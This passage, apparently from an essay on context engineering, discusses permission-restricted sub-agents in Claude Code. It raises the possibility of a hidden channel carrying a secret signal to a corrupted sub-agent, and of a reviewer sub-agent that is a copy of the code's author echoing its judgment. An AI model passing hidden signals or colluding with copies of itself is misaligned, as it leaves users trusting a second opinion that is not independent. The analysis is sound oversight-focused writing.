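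*Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes sub-agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that have separate contexts and restricted permissions. It argues that giving each sub-agent only the permissions it needs makes a system more reliable and easier to interpret. Restricted permissions can limit the damage a corrupted sub-agent does, even if a hidden channel reaches it, but they don't make its reasons for acting easier to see.

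A hidden channel would leave the main benefit of these systems intact, because a sub-agent saves just as much context whether or not it receives a secret signal. But users may expect more from the isolation than it provides. A programmer who asks a fresh sub-agent to review some code may treat its approval as a second opinion, even though the reviewer is often a copy of the model that wrote the code, and the agent that writes its instructions may already have decided the code is fine.
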